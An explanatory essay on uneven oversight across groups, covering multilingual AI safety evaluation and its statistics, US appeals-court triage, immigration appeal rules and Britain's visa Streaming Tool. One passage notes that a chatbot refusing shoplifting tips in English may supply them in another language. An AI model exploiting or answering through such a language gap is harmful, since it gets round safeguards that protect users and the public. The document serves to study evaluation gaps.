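# Uneven Oversight of AI Systems Across User Groups, Languages and Regions

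## What oversight depth is and how thin review hides failures

Uneven oversight of an AI system means that people check and correct its behaviour more closely for some users than for others. One system now often serves many populations, such as a chatbot that answers in dozens of languages or a scoring tool that sorts applicants of every nationality. The people who test these systems are much less varied. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), standard safety benchmarks come from teams that write in English and cluster in a few jurisdictions. It is an open question whether failures that reviewers would have found and fixed elsewhere persist among the less closely watched groups. This question is older than AI. United States federal appeals courts, for instance, practise two-tier processing, giving some cases full individual consideration and others a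 shortened, standardised procedure.

A company might offer the same chatbot, with the same stated safeguards, in English and Swahili. Expert reviewers might read thousands of the English answers, argue over the hard ones and test again after every update, while a handful of people spot-check the Swahili answers to a few dozen prompts translated from English.

Review can be thin even when testers are trying to do better. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere ran safety tests on two language models in ten languages. The team ran the English tests three times to check whether the results were consistent, but ran the Swahili tests once. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, so the team added spot checks.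 It also used an automated judge, a model that grades another model's answers in place of a human reviewer. One Swahili answer opened with "Samahani, siwezi" (sorry, I can't), but the judge recorded no refusal. Catching the mistake required people who could read Swahili.

### The four parts of oversight depth

Oversight depth is how much competent checking, human or automated, a system's outputs get for a given group, and how reliably the errors found are corrected. It depends on the share of outputs reviewed, the reviewer's competence and independence from the first decision, and what happens to the findings.

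*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, illustrates both the share of answers reviewed and the competence of the reviewers. GPT-4o graded the answers, and human annotators checked 3,000 of them, or 5%. That share is small, but the eighteen annotators each knew English and at least one Indic language, and they drew their sample evenly across languages, models and types of harm. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer learns more from this check than from a full review by people who rely on machine translation, though a score of 0.64 still leaves many answers in dispute.

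A review is independent when the reviewer reaches a view without relying on the verdict being reviewed. In the joint exercise, the annotators of the Japanese answers could see which model had written each answer and how the automated judge had graded it, and their section of the report recommends hiding both. The Korean team found that seeing the automated judge's output sometimes helped a reviewer to reconsider. This may well have improved the labels, but it also makes later agreement between the reviewer and the judge weaker evidence that either was right.

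Institutions can lack independence too. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue evaluating over time. Kenya's institute annotated the Swahili answers in the joint exercise, while Singapore's ran the models. In a later exercise Kenya also wrote test tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. An institute in that position can report bad answers among those it receives, but it has less freedom to look for others.

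A failure can go uncorrected even after checks have found it. Gaikwad gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and which manufacturers calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. Researchers documented the resulting error in 2005, but a 2020 study still found that Black patients had dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal nearly three times as often as white patients did. For AI systems, Gaikwad identifies reporting as the weak point, because which incidents reach a developer depends on who reports them, in what language and through which institution. Faster patching doesn't help when a report never reaches the developer.

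### Checking the person and checking the decision

Oversight depth counts only checks made on a person's behalf to find out whether the system wronged them. A lender that goes through an applicant's bank statements line by line, telephones the employer and asks for more papers is checking whether the applicant is lying. This work doesn't add to oversight depth because it doesn't test whether the lender's scoring tool marked the applicant down by mistake.

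Reviewers can check a group closely for fraud while doing little to catch errors that harm its members. Staffing figures do not show this difference, because time spent looking for fraud and time spent looking for wrongful refusals both count as "review". An official who rereads a file for signs of deceit may also notice an error that hurt the applicant, but this helps only if the official has the authority and a reason to correct it.

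### Misalignment, lack of ability and human feedback

Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users intend, as distinct from failure through lack of ability. In the joint exercise, the Kenyan annotators saw Swahili answers that repeated the prompt or dealt with a different question, which look like failures of ability. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat who writes for the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, gives a different kind of example, in which a chatbot that refuses to give shoplifting tips in English may give them in another language. If the tips are usable, the model was able to interpret and answer the request, so the failure was in the safeguard.

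Weak ability can also make a system look safe. Gaikwad tested a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in English and five other languages. Some prompts asked for copyrighted text. The model reproduced song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. A naive count would have made the model look safer in Yoruba than in English, so Gaikwad left those prompts out of the results.

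Much of a chatbot's intended behaviour comes from training on human feedback, which adjusts the model towards answers that raters or users prefer. Usually, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores higher. Some developers also use feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. This training reinforces whatever people approve of, including errors they did not notice. Raters therefore help oversee the system as well as train it. If few of them read Swahili, the chatbot's behaviour in Swahili depends largely on how well what it learned in English carries over.

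### How many failures a review can find

Let a system fail a group at rate *p*, with each failure independent of the others, and let a reviewer examine *n* outputs drawn at random. A single output is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 in 1,000 outputs is a failure, a team that reviews 10,000 outputs has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one failure. A team that reviews 50 has about a 5% chance. If its reviewers also overlook half the failures, they catch only 1 per 2,000 outputs on average, and the chance falls to about 2.5%. Reaching a 95% chance would take roughly 3,000 reviews by someone who never misses a failure, or 6,000 by someone who misses half.

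Animal-health researchers use the same calculation. Chamsai, Ketchim and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals*, tested samples from 1,248 animals in Thailand and found no virus. They calculate that if 0.5% of the animals had carried it, the chance of at least one positive result would have been 99.81%.

The formula can also show how high the failure rate could be after a review that finds no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval after *n* checks without a failure. Drug-safety specialists rely on it, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also holds for subgroups, such as patients of one sex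 or age band. The limit is 0.24% for the Thai animals. For 50 chatbot answers it is 6%, sixty times the failure rate in the example above. If the reviewer misses half the failures, it rises to 12%.

This applies to English too. Gaikwad's test found no unsafe answers to 50 standard English prompts and, using a slightly different method, put the upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers at 7.1%. The error bars that many evaluations report would have hidden this uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual standard error, √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed rate, is zero whenever *r* is zero, so 50 passes out of 50 look like a certainty. They recommend intervals that keep a width above zero in such cases, including the one Gaikwad used.

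All of these figures assume a random sample of independent outputs, but spot checks often don't provide one. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as its example. If data covering 99% of a city's residents contains no reports of burglary, that suggests burglary is at least rare. The same absence is much weaker evidence when the data covers only 10% of residents, who may also live on the quieter streets.

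Similar items also carry less information. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction for animals from the same herd: divide the sample size by 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number sampled per herd and *ρ* measures how alike herd-mates are. The same correction can apply to translated prompts that share a template. If 50 prompts come from five templates, ten to a template, and *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8 and the 50 prompts are worth about 18. Even if no failures are found, the failure rate could still be around one in six.

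Extrapolation can partly make up for small samples. Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query will produce a bad answer, for example by sampling many answers to it, rather than checking only one. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to predict the worst risk in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

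A small test can still be useful, but the method assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, which is doubtful for prompts translated from English. The method also requires someone who can recognise a harmful answer in Swahili.

### How an average hides a group

Even an accurate failure rate can hide problems in one group if it covers all users at once. Suppose 95% of a system's traffic fails at a rate of 0.1% and the other 5%, from one language group, fails at 3%. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 3%, or about 0.25%. A reviewer who sees only the overall rate can't tell that the system fails thirty times as often for that group as for everyone else, or that the group accounts for about 60% of all failures.

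Trends can mislead in the same way. If the small group's failure rate rises from 3% to 4% while the majority's falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, the overall rate stays at about 0.25%, and a manager who watches only that figure will think the product is stable.

Random sampling from all traffic does not help much, because it finds too few failures for most reviewers to see a pattern. A sample of 1,000 outputs would contain around 50 from the small group. On average, one or two of those would be failures, and the sample would include about one failure from the majority.

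The remedy is the subgroup result, a figure reported separately for one population. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) calls such breakdowns remarkably effective at exposing differences in performance, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public leaderboards that rank language models. But a breakdown divides the sample into smaller groups, and the rule of three then applies to each group. A test of 1,000 outputs may give a useful estimate of the average but very little information about a group with 50 of them. Testers therefore have to sample small groups more heavily than their share of traffic, which makes testing more expensive.

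### Errors that nobody can count

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer can tell whether any output was wrong, but often the first decision prevents anyone from observing the true outcome in some cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) call this problem selective labels in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on release only if a judge releases the defendant.

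*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a company that wanted to know whether an AI system would make better lending decisions than its loan officers. When the system would have decided differently from an officer, the company could use repayment records to tell who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused applicants had no loan to repay.

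A lender can see when it has lent to someone who defaults, because it loses money. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant is harmed but nobody sees the mistake. This partly explains why an organisation may scrutinise applicants much harder than its own refusals, without any ill will towards them.

Statistical methods can only limit the damage. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. D'Amour, discussing work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that comparing the loan officers with the AI system yields a range instead of a single number. In the simplest case, the width of the range is (1 + *ℓ*) times the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the system would have accepted, where *ℓ* is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of approving a bad one. The range therefore tends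 to be widest for the groups that officers refuse most often, whose members have the most reason to want a precise answer. Data from a randomised trial of two human-run procedures can narrow the range.

The problem also occurs outside lending. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies from medical diagnosis, child welfare, policing, hiring and content moderation.

An error log can make a group with little review appear to have fewer errors, because it includes only the errors found in outputs that someone checked. Suppose two groups each receive 10,000 outputs with the same true error rate of 1%, and reviewers check 20% of the outputs for the first group and 1% for the second. They will record about 20 errors for the first group and about one for the second. Dividing recorded errors by the number of outputs checked corrects the comparison if reviewers chose outputs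 at random. It does not if they checked only outputs that drew complaints, because outputs given to people who cannot complain in the company's language are then missing from both counts.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

A group may get thin review and suffer many failures without the thin review causing them. Another obvious possible cause is that the model lacks ability. Schlaepfer attributes chatbots' weak performance in low-resource languages to design choices and scarce training data, both driven by market forces. Low-resource languages are those with little digital text to train or test on, however many people speak them. If these causes explain all the failures, extra Swahili reviewers would find more failures but be able to fix few of them. Lack of ability is probably not the full explanation when a model fluently answers a request in another language that it refuses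 in English.

A group's cases may also be harder. Its members may mix two languages in their writing, send lower-quality photographs or have shorter credit histories, so equal review would still leave unequal failure rates. A fair comparison uses cases of similar difficulty. The gap may also come from how it was measured. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* advises practitioners to check whether a difference between groups is real before trying to remedy it, because biased labels, skewed selection or confounding factors can produce an apparent difference. Biased labels are a particular problem because observational data alone cannot reveal them.

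Finally, thin review may be deliberate and right. Reviewers' time is limited, so it makes sense to focus on groups where failures are most likely or most harmful. Stevenson treats this kind of risk-based sampling as an established design in disease surveillance, alongside representative sampling. This is a serious defence, but it requires an estimate of each group's risk, and organisations usually base that estimate on their own error records. A group that nobody checks will have few recorded errors. Unless reviewers keep examining some randomly chosen outputs from every group, including those ranked safest, the lack of recorded errors will keep supporting a low risk ranking even if it is wrong.

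## Two tiers of review in the United States federal appeals courts

Judges in the United States federal appeals courts have long reviewed some cases far more thoroughly than others, depending on how much attention they expect each case to need. A party who loses in a federal trial court can usually appeal, and twelve regional courts, known as circuits, hear most of these appeals. An appeal is a form of oversight, because judges who did not make the first decision check it for errors. The courts keep records on nearly every case, so researchers can measure part of the difference in review.

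### How an appeal is sorted

Soon after an appeal arrives, the court decides whether judges will hear oral argument. In *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (2023), the law professor Merritt McAlister explains that most circuits leave this screening largely to central staff or default rules. By default, the Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, sends appeals by people without a lawyer and most immigration appeals to the track without oral argument. The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver and the least busy of the twelve, appears to be the only one where judges do all the screening themselves.

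In the traditional model of an argued case, the judges question the lawyers and then discuss the case face to face. One judge drafts an opinion with help from a law clerk, and the others comment on the draft. If the court publishes the opinion, it becomes precedent that binds later panels.

In an appeal without argument, a staff attorney, who works for the whole court rather than one judge, usually reads both sides' papers and drafts a short decision, which judges then sign. The former appeals judge Richard Posner, whom McAlister quotes, thought judges must have a strong tendency to sign "with little real consideration of the case". The law professors William Richman and William Reynolds describe the result as two separate tracks of justice, in which judges give some appeals a great deal of attention and others a few minutes.

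Most appeals on the second track end in an "unpublished" decision, which the court leaves out of the official reports and does not treat as binding precedent. Later litigants may still cite it for any persuasive value it has.

Judges built this system themselves as caseloads rose. McAlister reports that the caseload grew by 900% between 1960 and 1988, while the number of judgeships went from 68 to 167. Richman and Reynolds argue that judges could have asked Congress for many more colleagues but resisted doing so. Appeals have since fallen, from 68,473 in the year to September 2005 to 44,546 in the year to September 2021, yet the unpublished share of decisions on the merits rose from 81.6% to 86.3%. In an earlier article, *Downright Indifference* (2020), McAlister examined twenty years of data and found no correlation between the courts' use of unpublished decisions and their overall caseload.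 Lack of time may explain why the courts adopted the second track, but it does not explain well why they now use it more.

### Who gets a published opinion

Rachel Brown, Ford and colleagues, in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (2022), compared publication rates using official records of more than 400,000 appeals. Between 2008 and 2018, people who represented themselves got a published opinion in only 2.1% of their appeals, and were twelve times less likely to get one than people with lawyers. The rate was 5% for civil appeals involving prisoners and 6.3% for appeals from the Board of Immigration Appeals, compared with 17.4% for civil appeals in general and 37.9% for appeals in civil cases originally brought by the United States government.

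Part of the gap comes from refusals of permission to appeal, which courts rarely publish. Prisoners who lose a habeas corpus case, which challenges the lawfulness of their imprisonment, often need the court's permission to appeal. Leaving out those refusals raises the publication rate from 5% to 9.4% for prisoners, but only from 2.1% to 2.8% for self-represented people. Brown and colleagues say their figures do not show that being in prison or lacking a lawyer causes a ruling to go unpublished. Appeals from these groups may raise weaker or less novel points.

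### How much reasoning the others get

McAlister compared unpublished decisions with each other because publication rates do not show how much explanation people receive when a court leaves a decision unpublished. Research assistants used Bloomberg Law, a commercial database, to collect decisions that the twelve courts issued in the first half of 2017. They counted the words in each, leaving out headings and any concurring or dissenting opinions. McAlister then matched the decisions to official case records, which show whether the appellant had a lawyer, whether judges heard argument and how the case ended. This produced a set of 11,065 decisions on the merits.

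The main comparison covers appeals that had no oral argument and ended in an unpublished decision upholding the ruling below. These decisions averaged 1,084 words when the appellant had a lawyer and 666 when the appellant did not. McAlister describes the shorter decisions as about half the length of the others, though the actual figure is 61%. The gap widens when criminal appeals are excluded from the represented group.

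The averages also vary greatly between circuits:

| Circuit | Average words, with a lawyer | Average words, without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1,931 | 1,170 |
| Fourth | 621 | 178 |
| Eighth | 818 | 218 |
| Ninth | 444 | 346 |
| Tenth | 2,186 | 1,366 |
| Eleventh | 1,600 | 1,450 |

At the extremes, an appellant without a lawyer in the Fourth Circuit, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina, received less than a tenth as many words as one with a lawyer in the Tenth Circuit. Most of that difference comes from the circuit. Appellants without lawyers received nearly eight times as many words in the Tenth Circuit as in the Fourth, while within the Tenth, appellants with lawyers received only 1.6 times as many as those without.

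Geography could therefore have produced some of the national gap, if people without lawyers tended to appeal in circuits that write short decisions. If represented appellants had filed in each circuit in the same proportions as unrepresented ones, their decisions would have averaged about 990 words instead of 1,084, based on McAlister's circuit averages, so geography accounts for less than a quarter of the gap. But in the Fifth Circuit the median decision was almost the same length for both groups, and in the Ninth it was slightly longer for people without lawyers.

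McAlister acknowledges that word count is only a proxy for reasoning. A judge can answer a hopeless argument properly in a hundred words, and a long decision may consist mostly of stock paragraphs. The research assistants also judged whether each decision gave reasons. Another assistant who checked about 400 entries disagreed on 12.4% of these judgements but on only 1% of the simpler fields, such as word count, so McAlister relied on length. Circuits with longer decisions tended to have fewer that lacked reasons of their own (a correlation of −0.53), but this supports the proxy only modestly because there are just twelve circuits.

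The study also assumes that cases in the two groups are equally complex. This is harder to defend, because lawyers turn down weak cases, and people without one may have simpler appeals that need less explanation. McAlister offers some evidence that this doesn't explain the gap. Prisoners with lawyers received 1,455 words on average and prisoners without them 638, so the gap persists within one broad type of litigant. But lawyers choose among prisoners' cases too, and only 90 of the 800 prisoners had one. McAlister also argues that people without lawyers are not unusually prone to frivolous filings, because they asked for a rehearing about as often as appellants overall. This evidence is weak, since people may give up or persist whether their cases are good or bad, and those without lawyers asked nearly twice as often as people with lawyers on the same track.

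The comparison between neighbouring circuits is more persuasive. People without lawyers bring more than half of the appeals in both the Third and the Fourth Circuits, yet they received more than six times as many words in the Third. Their cases are unlikely to have been six times as complex there, so each court's habits must explain much of the difference. This comparison does not show how much of the gap between people with and without lawyers in the same court is justified.

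The Third Circuit's procedure may be one source of that gap. Its judges schedule many appeals by people with lawyers for argument and later cancel the hearing, but their chambers still draft the decisions. Appeals by people without lawyers go to staff attorneys from the start. Two appeals decided without argument may therefore have received quite different amounts of a judge's time.

### Decisions that are hard to find

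Bloomberg Law had 11,065 decisions, but official records listed 18,182 for the same six months, which suggested that about 39% were missing from the database. McAlister had estimated 27% in a 2021 article. Some of the apparent shortfall came from an error in the official records. The Third Circuit had separately listed more than 500 appeals in one product-liability dispute, although a single opinion resolved them all. After excluding these and other likely duplicates, McAlister counted about 6,370 missing decisions.

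Federal law requires courts to post their "written opinions" on free websites, but courts disagree about which decisions qualify. Commercial databases take most of their material from those websites. Decisions that courts don't post stay in the federal docket system, where the public can read them for a fee. A person who doesn't already know that a case exists is unlikely to find it there.

About 85% of the missing decisions involved prisoners, criminal defendants or immigrants. The appellant had no lawyer in 72% of them, compared with 49% of appeals generally. The courts themselves reported that over three quarters of the missing decisions contained some reasoning. Almost nothing was missing from the District of Columbia Circuit, so full coverage is possible, at least for a court with a small caseload.

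Nearly 7% of the missing appeal outcomes at least arguably favoured the appellant, because the court reversed all or part of the ruling under appeal or sent the case back. The courts also granted 10.7% of the missing requests made directly to them, most of which came from prisoners seeking permission to file another habeas petition. Other prisoners would have good reason to cite these successes. The figures are for 2017, and the databases may have improved since.

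### Why errors are harder to find

People usually discover an error in a judicial decision by reading the court's reasons. A judge can compare the reasoning in a staff attorney's draft with the arguments in the briefs before signing it. The losing side can point to a mistake when it asks for a rehearing, and a later litigant can show that two panels treated the same issue differently. Scholars can look for patterns across thousands of cases. A templated 150-word decision saying that the court has reviewed the record and found no error gives all of them little reasoning to check. Its text may be the same whether the court overlooked an argument or considered it carefully and rejected it.

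Missing decisions make this worse. Government lawyers may remember a missing decision because their office fought the case, but a prisoner with a similar claim probably won't know about it. Scholars also have trouble getting these decisions. McAlister could use official records to describe them by type and outcome, but there were too many to retrieve by hand, so the study doesn't include their wording. McAlister expects them to be shorter than the rest and expects that including them would widen the gap.

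Limited review may also produce results that seem to justify it. Courts expect appeals by people without lawyers to fail, partly because most have failed before. McAlister suggests that brief, unpublished decisions slow the development of law in the areas where these people most often litigate, such as prisoners' civil rights. Later claims then have less precedent to rely on and continue to lose, which makes the original sorting look sensible.

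### The case for triage

The law professor Marin Levy has written what McAlister calls the most comprehensive defence of this system. Levy argues that because judges' attention is scarce, courts should direct it where it does most to correct errors and develop the law, giving more to difficult or novel cases and less to repetitive or plainly frivolous ones. Levy also accepts less attention for appeals that have already had one meaningful review, such as immigration cases, which normally reach the federal courts after both an immigration judge and an appeals board have considered them.

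The argument is sound if courts sort appeals by difficulty. Levy says that courts should sort by the characteristics of the claims, not the status of the parties, and concedes that appeals by people without lawyers do not fit neatly into the low-risk categories. Yet several courts send these appeals to the second track by default. Ryan Copus, whom McAlister also cites, used machine learning to predict which appeals most need judges' attention, and concluded that lacking a lawyer is a reasonable but far from perfect sign of a weak case. About 10% of civil appeals by self-represented people had estimated error risks in the same range as other civil appeals. A court could use such a model to identify those appeals, but if the model learned from past reversals, the problem of selective labels would recur, because the model would underrate any kind of error that judges had tended to miss.

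McAlister agrees that not every appeal needs equal attention, but proposes a minimum standard. Congress would require every decision on the merits to identify the issues, explain the relevant law and apply it to the key facts, unless the court specifically found the appeal frivolous. Courts would also publish yearly figures on how they sort cases. The extra writing would take time away from other appeals. McAlister also concedes that more detailed rulings against prisoners could leave later prisoners with more adverse law to overcome, but considers the gain in accountability worth that risk.

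These studies show that courts give some groups less detailed reasons for their decisions, but not that courts decide those groups' cases wrongly more often, because no researcher re-decided the appeals. Reversal rates can't show this either. In the year to September 2021, the courts reversed 4.0% of rulings in cases brought by prisoners outside federal custody and 11.7% in civil cases that did not involve the federal government. This difference could arise because prisoners' appeals are weaker or because judges overlook more of the errors in prisoners' cases.

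The nearest thing to causal evidence is Bert Huang's (2011) finding, cited by McAlister, that the burden on appeals judges affects the outcomes of appeals. McAlister concludes that heavy caseloads, triage or both have reduced reversals. Fewer reversals mean more uncorrected errors only if the lower courts were wrong in the cases that judges would otherwise have reversed. To find out, independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of cases from both tracks, much as the Board of Veterans' Appeals samples its own decisions to check their quality.

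### Dismissal by default at the Board of Immigration Appeals

In 2026 the United States government moved to make full review the exception at the Board of Immigration Appeals. The Board is part of the Justice Department, not the courts. It hears appeals from immigration judges, who decide whether the government may deport someone. A person who loses before the Board can ask a federal appeals court to review the case.

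Under the older procedure, the Board had to consider every appeal on its merits unless one of a few narrow grounds for dismissal applied, such as a missed deadline. A single member usually decided the case and could uphold the immigration judge's decision without writing an opinion, but only after concluding that the result was correct.

The Executive Office for Immigration Review's interim rule of 6 February 2026, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), removed that requirement for most new appeals. A single member would dismiss each appeal "without further consideration" or refer it to the whole Board. The appeal would go ahead only if a majority of the permanent members voted to hear it within ten days of its filing. Otherwise it would fail automatically, and the immigration judge's reasoning would stand as the government's final position. The rule also cut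 the time to appeal from 30 days to 10, except in many asylum cases, and barred any argument the appellant had left out of the initial notice.

The agency justifies the rule by citing a backlog that grew from 37,285 appeals in 2015 to 202,946 in 2025. It argues that quick dismissal would let people go to a federal court within weeks instead of waiting years for a Board decision that would probably go against them. It also argues that more staff would not solve the problem, because the Board completed more cases per quarter after the Justice Department cut its authorised size from 28 members to 15 in 2025.

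The agency also reports that the Board upheld 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits between October 2023 and mid-September 2025, or about 0.2%. This figure leaves out cases that the Board sent back to an immigration judge, which it may do for many reasons. It also comes from the Board, whose poor management the agency blames for the backlog. The low success rate could mean that immigration judges seldom err or that the Board seldom notices their errors.

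The rule is inconsistent about how much review an appeal would receive. Under its operative text, the single member would dismiss the appeal without further consideration, but the agency promises in a footnote to its explanation that the Board will consider the entire record. In either case, Board members would vote before the parties had filed their full written arguments. Only a third of people in deportation proceedings had a lawyer in 2024, so many appellants would have to set out every argument within ten days without legal help.

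The change also weakens one part of Levy's defence. Federal courts can reasonably give immigration cases less attention if the Board has already reviewed them properly. But if the Board dismisses most appeals after little or no reading, a staff attorney at a federal appeals court may be the first person outside the immigration judge's courtroom to examine the case closely.

Five non-profit organisations sued, and on 8 March 2026 the United States District Court for the District of Columbia struck down much of the interim rule in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). Federal agencies must normally let the public comment on a major rule before it takes effect, but the agency had invited comments until 8 April while keeping the effective date of 9 March. Sofia Valdez (2026), in *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December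 17*, lists the three parts the court struck down: default dismissal, the shorter deadline and the bar on arguments missing from the notice. The court left some lesser changes in place, including a requirement that both sides file their written arguments at the same time, because the organisations had not shown that these would cause them irreparable injury. It did not decide whether default dismissal would be lawful if the agency followed the proper procedure.

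The Justice Department published a final rule on 17 November 2026 after receiving 1,615 comments, and Valdez reports that it restores all three blocked parts. The department maintains that a summary dismissal does not prevent the Board from examining the file. According to NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an index entry that reproduces the official abstract, the final rule makes only minor changes to the interim one and takes effect on 17 December 2026.

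## The British visa sorting tool and its replacement

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a program called the Streaming Tool to sort visa applications by risk. As in the American appeals courts, sorting affected how much attention a case received and was accompanied by stock wording. But the tool's rating also determined which decisions a manager had to check. Managers checked officers' decisions that departed from the rating, and usually nobody had to check those that matched it.

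The Home Office handled about 2.9 million visa applications in the year to March 2016, more than three quarters of them for visits. Much of the evidence about the tool comes from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, an official watchdog with access to Home Office files. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) examined two of the sixteen centres where officers decided applications.

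### How the tool rated applications

The tool put each application through a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that led to a colour rating. Green meant low risk, often because the applicant had kept to visa conditions before. Amber meant the evidence was limited or evenly balanced, and Red meant the applicant's circumstances made refusal more likely. Officials gave the tool data on past immigration abuses, such as visitors breaking the terms of their visas. Small changes could alter the ratings. When Croydon's version temporarily lost one question, some applications that would normally have been Green were rated Amber.

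The tool used nationality as one of its factors. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that the Home Office acknowledged this in a letter, and that the tool automatically gave a Red rating to anyone whose nationality was on an official list. British equality law generally forbids discrimination by nationality, but a minister may authorise "more rigorous examination" of visa applications from particular countries. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation.

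Officers' daily targets also depended on the rating. Croydon expected a trained officer to decide 75 Green applications from visitors in a day, or 35 Amber, or 25 Red. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that allows about 6 minutes for a Green application and 18 for a Red one. Istanbul's targets were similar, but officers there averaged 137 decisions a day at one point in late 2016, or just over three minutes each. Officers could use the extra time on Amber and Red cases to verify documents, telephone employers or interview sponsors, but these steps checked the applicant and did not review the officer's decision.

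### Which decisions a manager checked

An officer needed a manager's agreement before issuing a visa for a Red application, and a manager also had to review any refusal of a Green application. Bolt found no requirement for local managers to review decisions that matched the rating, except as part of general quality checks.

Bolt gives the number of visitor applications that Croydon decided in January and February 2017, with the percentage issued and refused for each colour. Multiplying these out shows how the rule divided the work:

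| Rating and decision | Approximate number | Review required because of the rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Green, issued | 13,070 | No |
| Green, refused | 490 | Yes |
| Amber, issued or refused | 3,660 | No |
| Red, issued | 3,120 | Yes |
| Red, refused | 3,300 | No |

About 3,600 decisions contradicted a Green or Red rating and so triggered a review. About 16,400 decisions agreed with the rating and did not trigger one, including about 3,300 refusals of Red applications. Managers also had to review some cases for other reasons, such as suspected deception or a bad immigration record, so they will have seen some of those refusals.

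The rule was a reasonable way to find surprising decisions but a poor way to find mistakes that the tool and the officer shared. Suppose the tool wrongly rated an honest visitor Red. If the officer disagreed and wanted to issue the visa, a manager had to examine the case, but if the officer made the same mistake, the refusal required no second review. Refusing was also easier for a busy officer, because it needed nobody's permission.

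Bolt warned of confirmation bias, in which an officer who has seen the rating unconsciously looks for evidence that supports it and discounts the rest. This would make shared mistakes more common, and the review rule would hide the increase. For example, if 1,000 honest applicants have Red ratings and officers wrongly refuse 10% of them, managers review the 900 approvals and miss 100 errors. If bias raises the wrongful refusals to 20%, managers review only 800 cases and miss 200 errors. Mismatches between ratings and decisions fall from 900 to 800, so a manager tracking them would think the tool was becoming more accurate.

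A wrongful refusal was also unlikely to come to light later, because nobody could see whether a refused visitor would have left on time. This is the problem of selective labels again, as with refused loans. Outside correction was weak too, since applicants refused an ordinary visit had no right of appeal to a tribunal. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of Administrative Reviews*, explains that since April 2015 only four kinds of immigration decision have carried that right, including decisions on asylum and human rights claims.

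### Doubtful approvals and doubtful refusals

Bolt was concerned about the unchecked Green approvals. They made up most decisions, officers made them fastest, and guidance told officers not to keep copies of the supporting documents. A wrong approval lets in someone who did not qualify, which matters for border control but does not harm the applicant. The same figures also imply a problem with unchecked Red refusals, though Bolt made no recommendation about it.

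The inspection's file samples suggest that refusals deserved at least as much attention as approvals. Before visiting the two centres, inspectors read 153 approvals and 157 refusals of applications for family visits and settlement in Britain, and disputed three of the approvals and eleven of the refusals. The numbers are small, and missing documents may have made bad approvals harder to spot. During the visits, inspectors read another 99 visitor visa refusals and disputed 16. The Home Office reversed six, upheld three and agreed to reassess the other seven.

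Eleven of the 16 came from a group of 49 refusals that Croydon made in January 2017, within the two months that the table covers. Bolt does not give their ratings, so they cannot show that Red refusals were wrong more often than others. But about three quarters of the visitor applications that Croydon refused in those two months were rated Red.

One disputed refusal concerned a delivery driver in Israel whose employer, a large soft drinks company, was paying for 700 staff and family members to visit Britain. Home Office staff contacted the company, which confirmed everything the driver had said. No one made sure that the officer deciding the case used this information, and the officer refused the visa, partly because the driver had supposedly not shown that the company could pay. After the inspectors objected, the Home Office withdrew the refusal, but the group had already travelled. The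 company then declined to fund a separate trip, and the Home Office refused the application again.

### Stock notes and superficial reviews

Home Office guidance required officers to write a note explaining why they had approved a visa. Of 40 such notes from Croydon, 25 were incomplete or generic, while none of the 40 from Istanbul were. Thirteen of the Croydon notes used nearly the same paragraph, which said that the officer had considered the applicant's circumstances but did not describe them. In another case the standard text recorded that staff had carried out extra checks when they had not. Croydon staff told inspectors that they had been trained to write individual notes, but that local instructions were to copy and paste.

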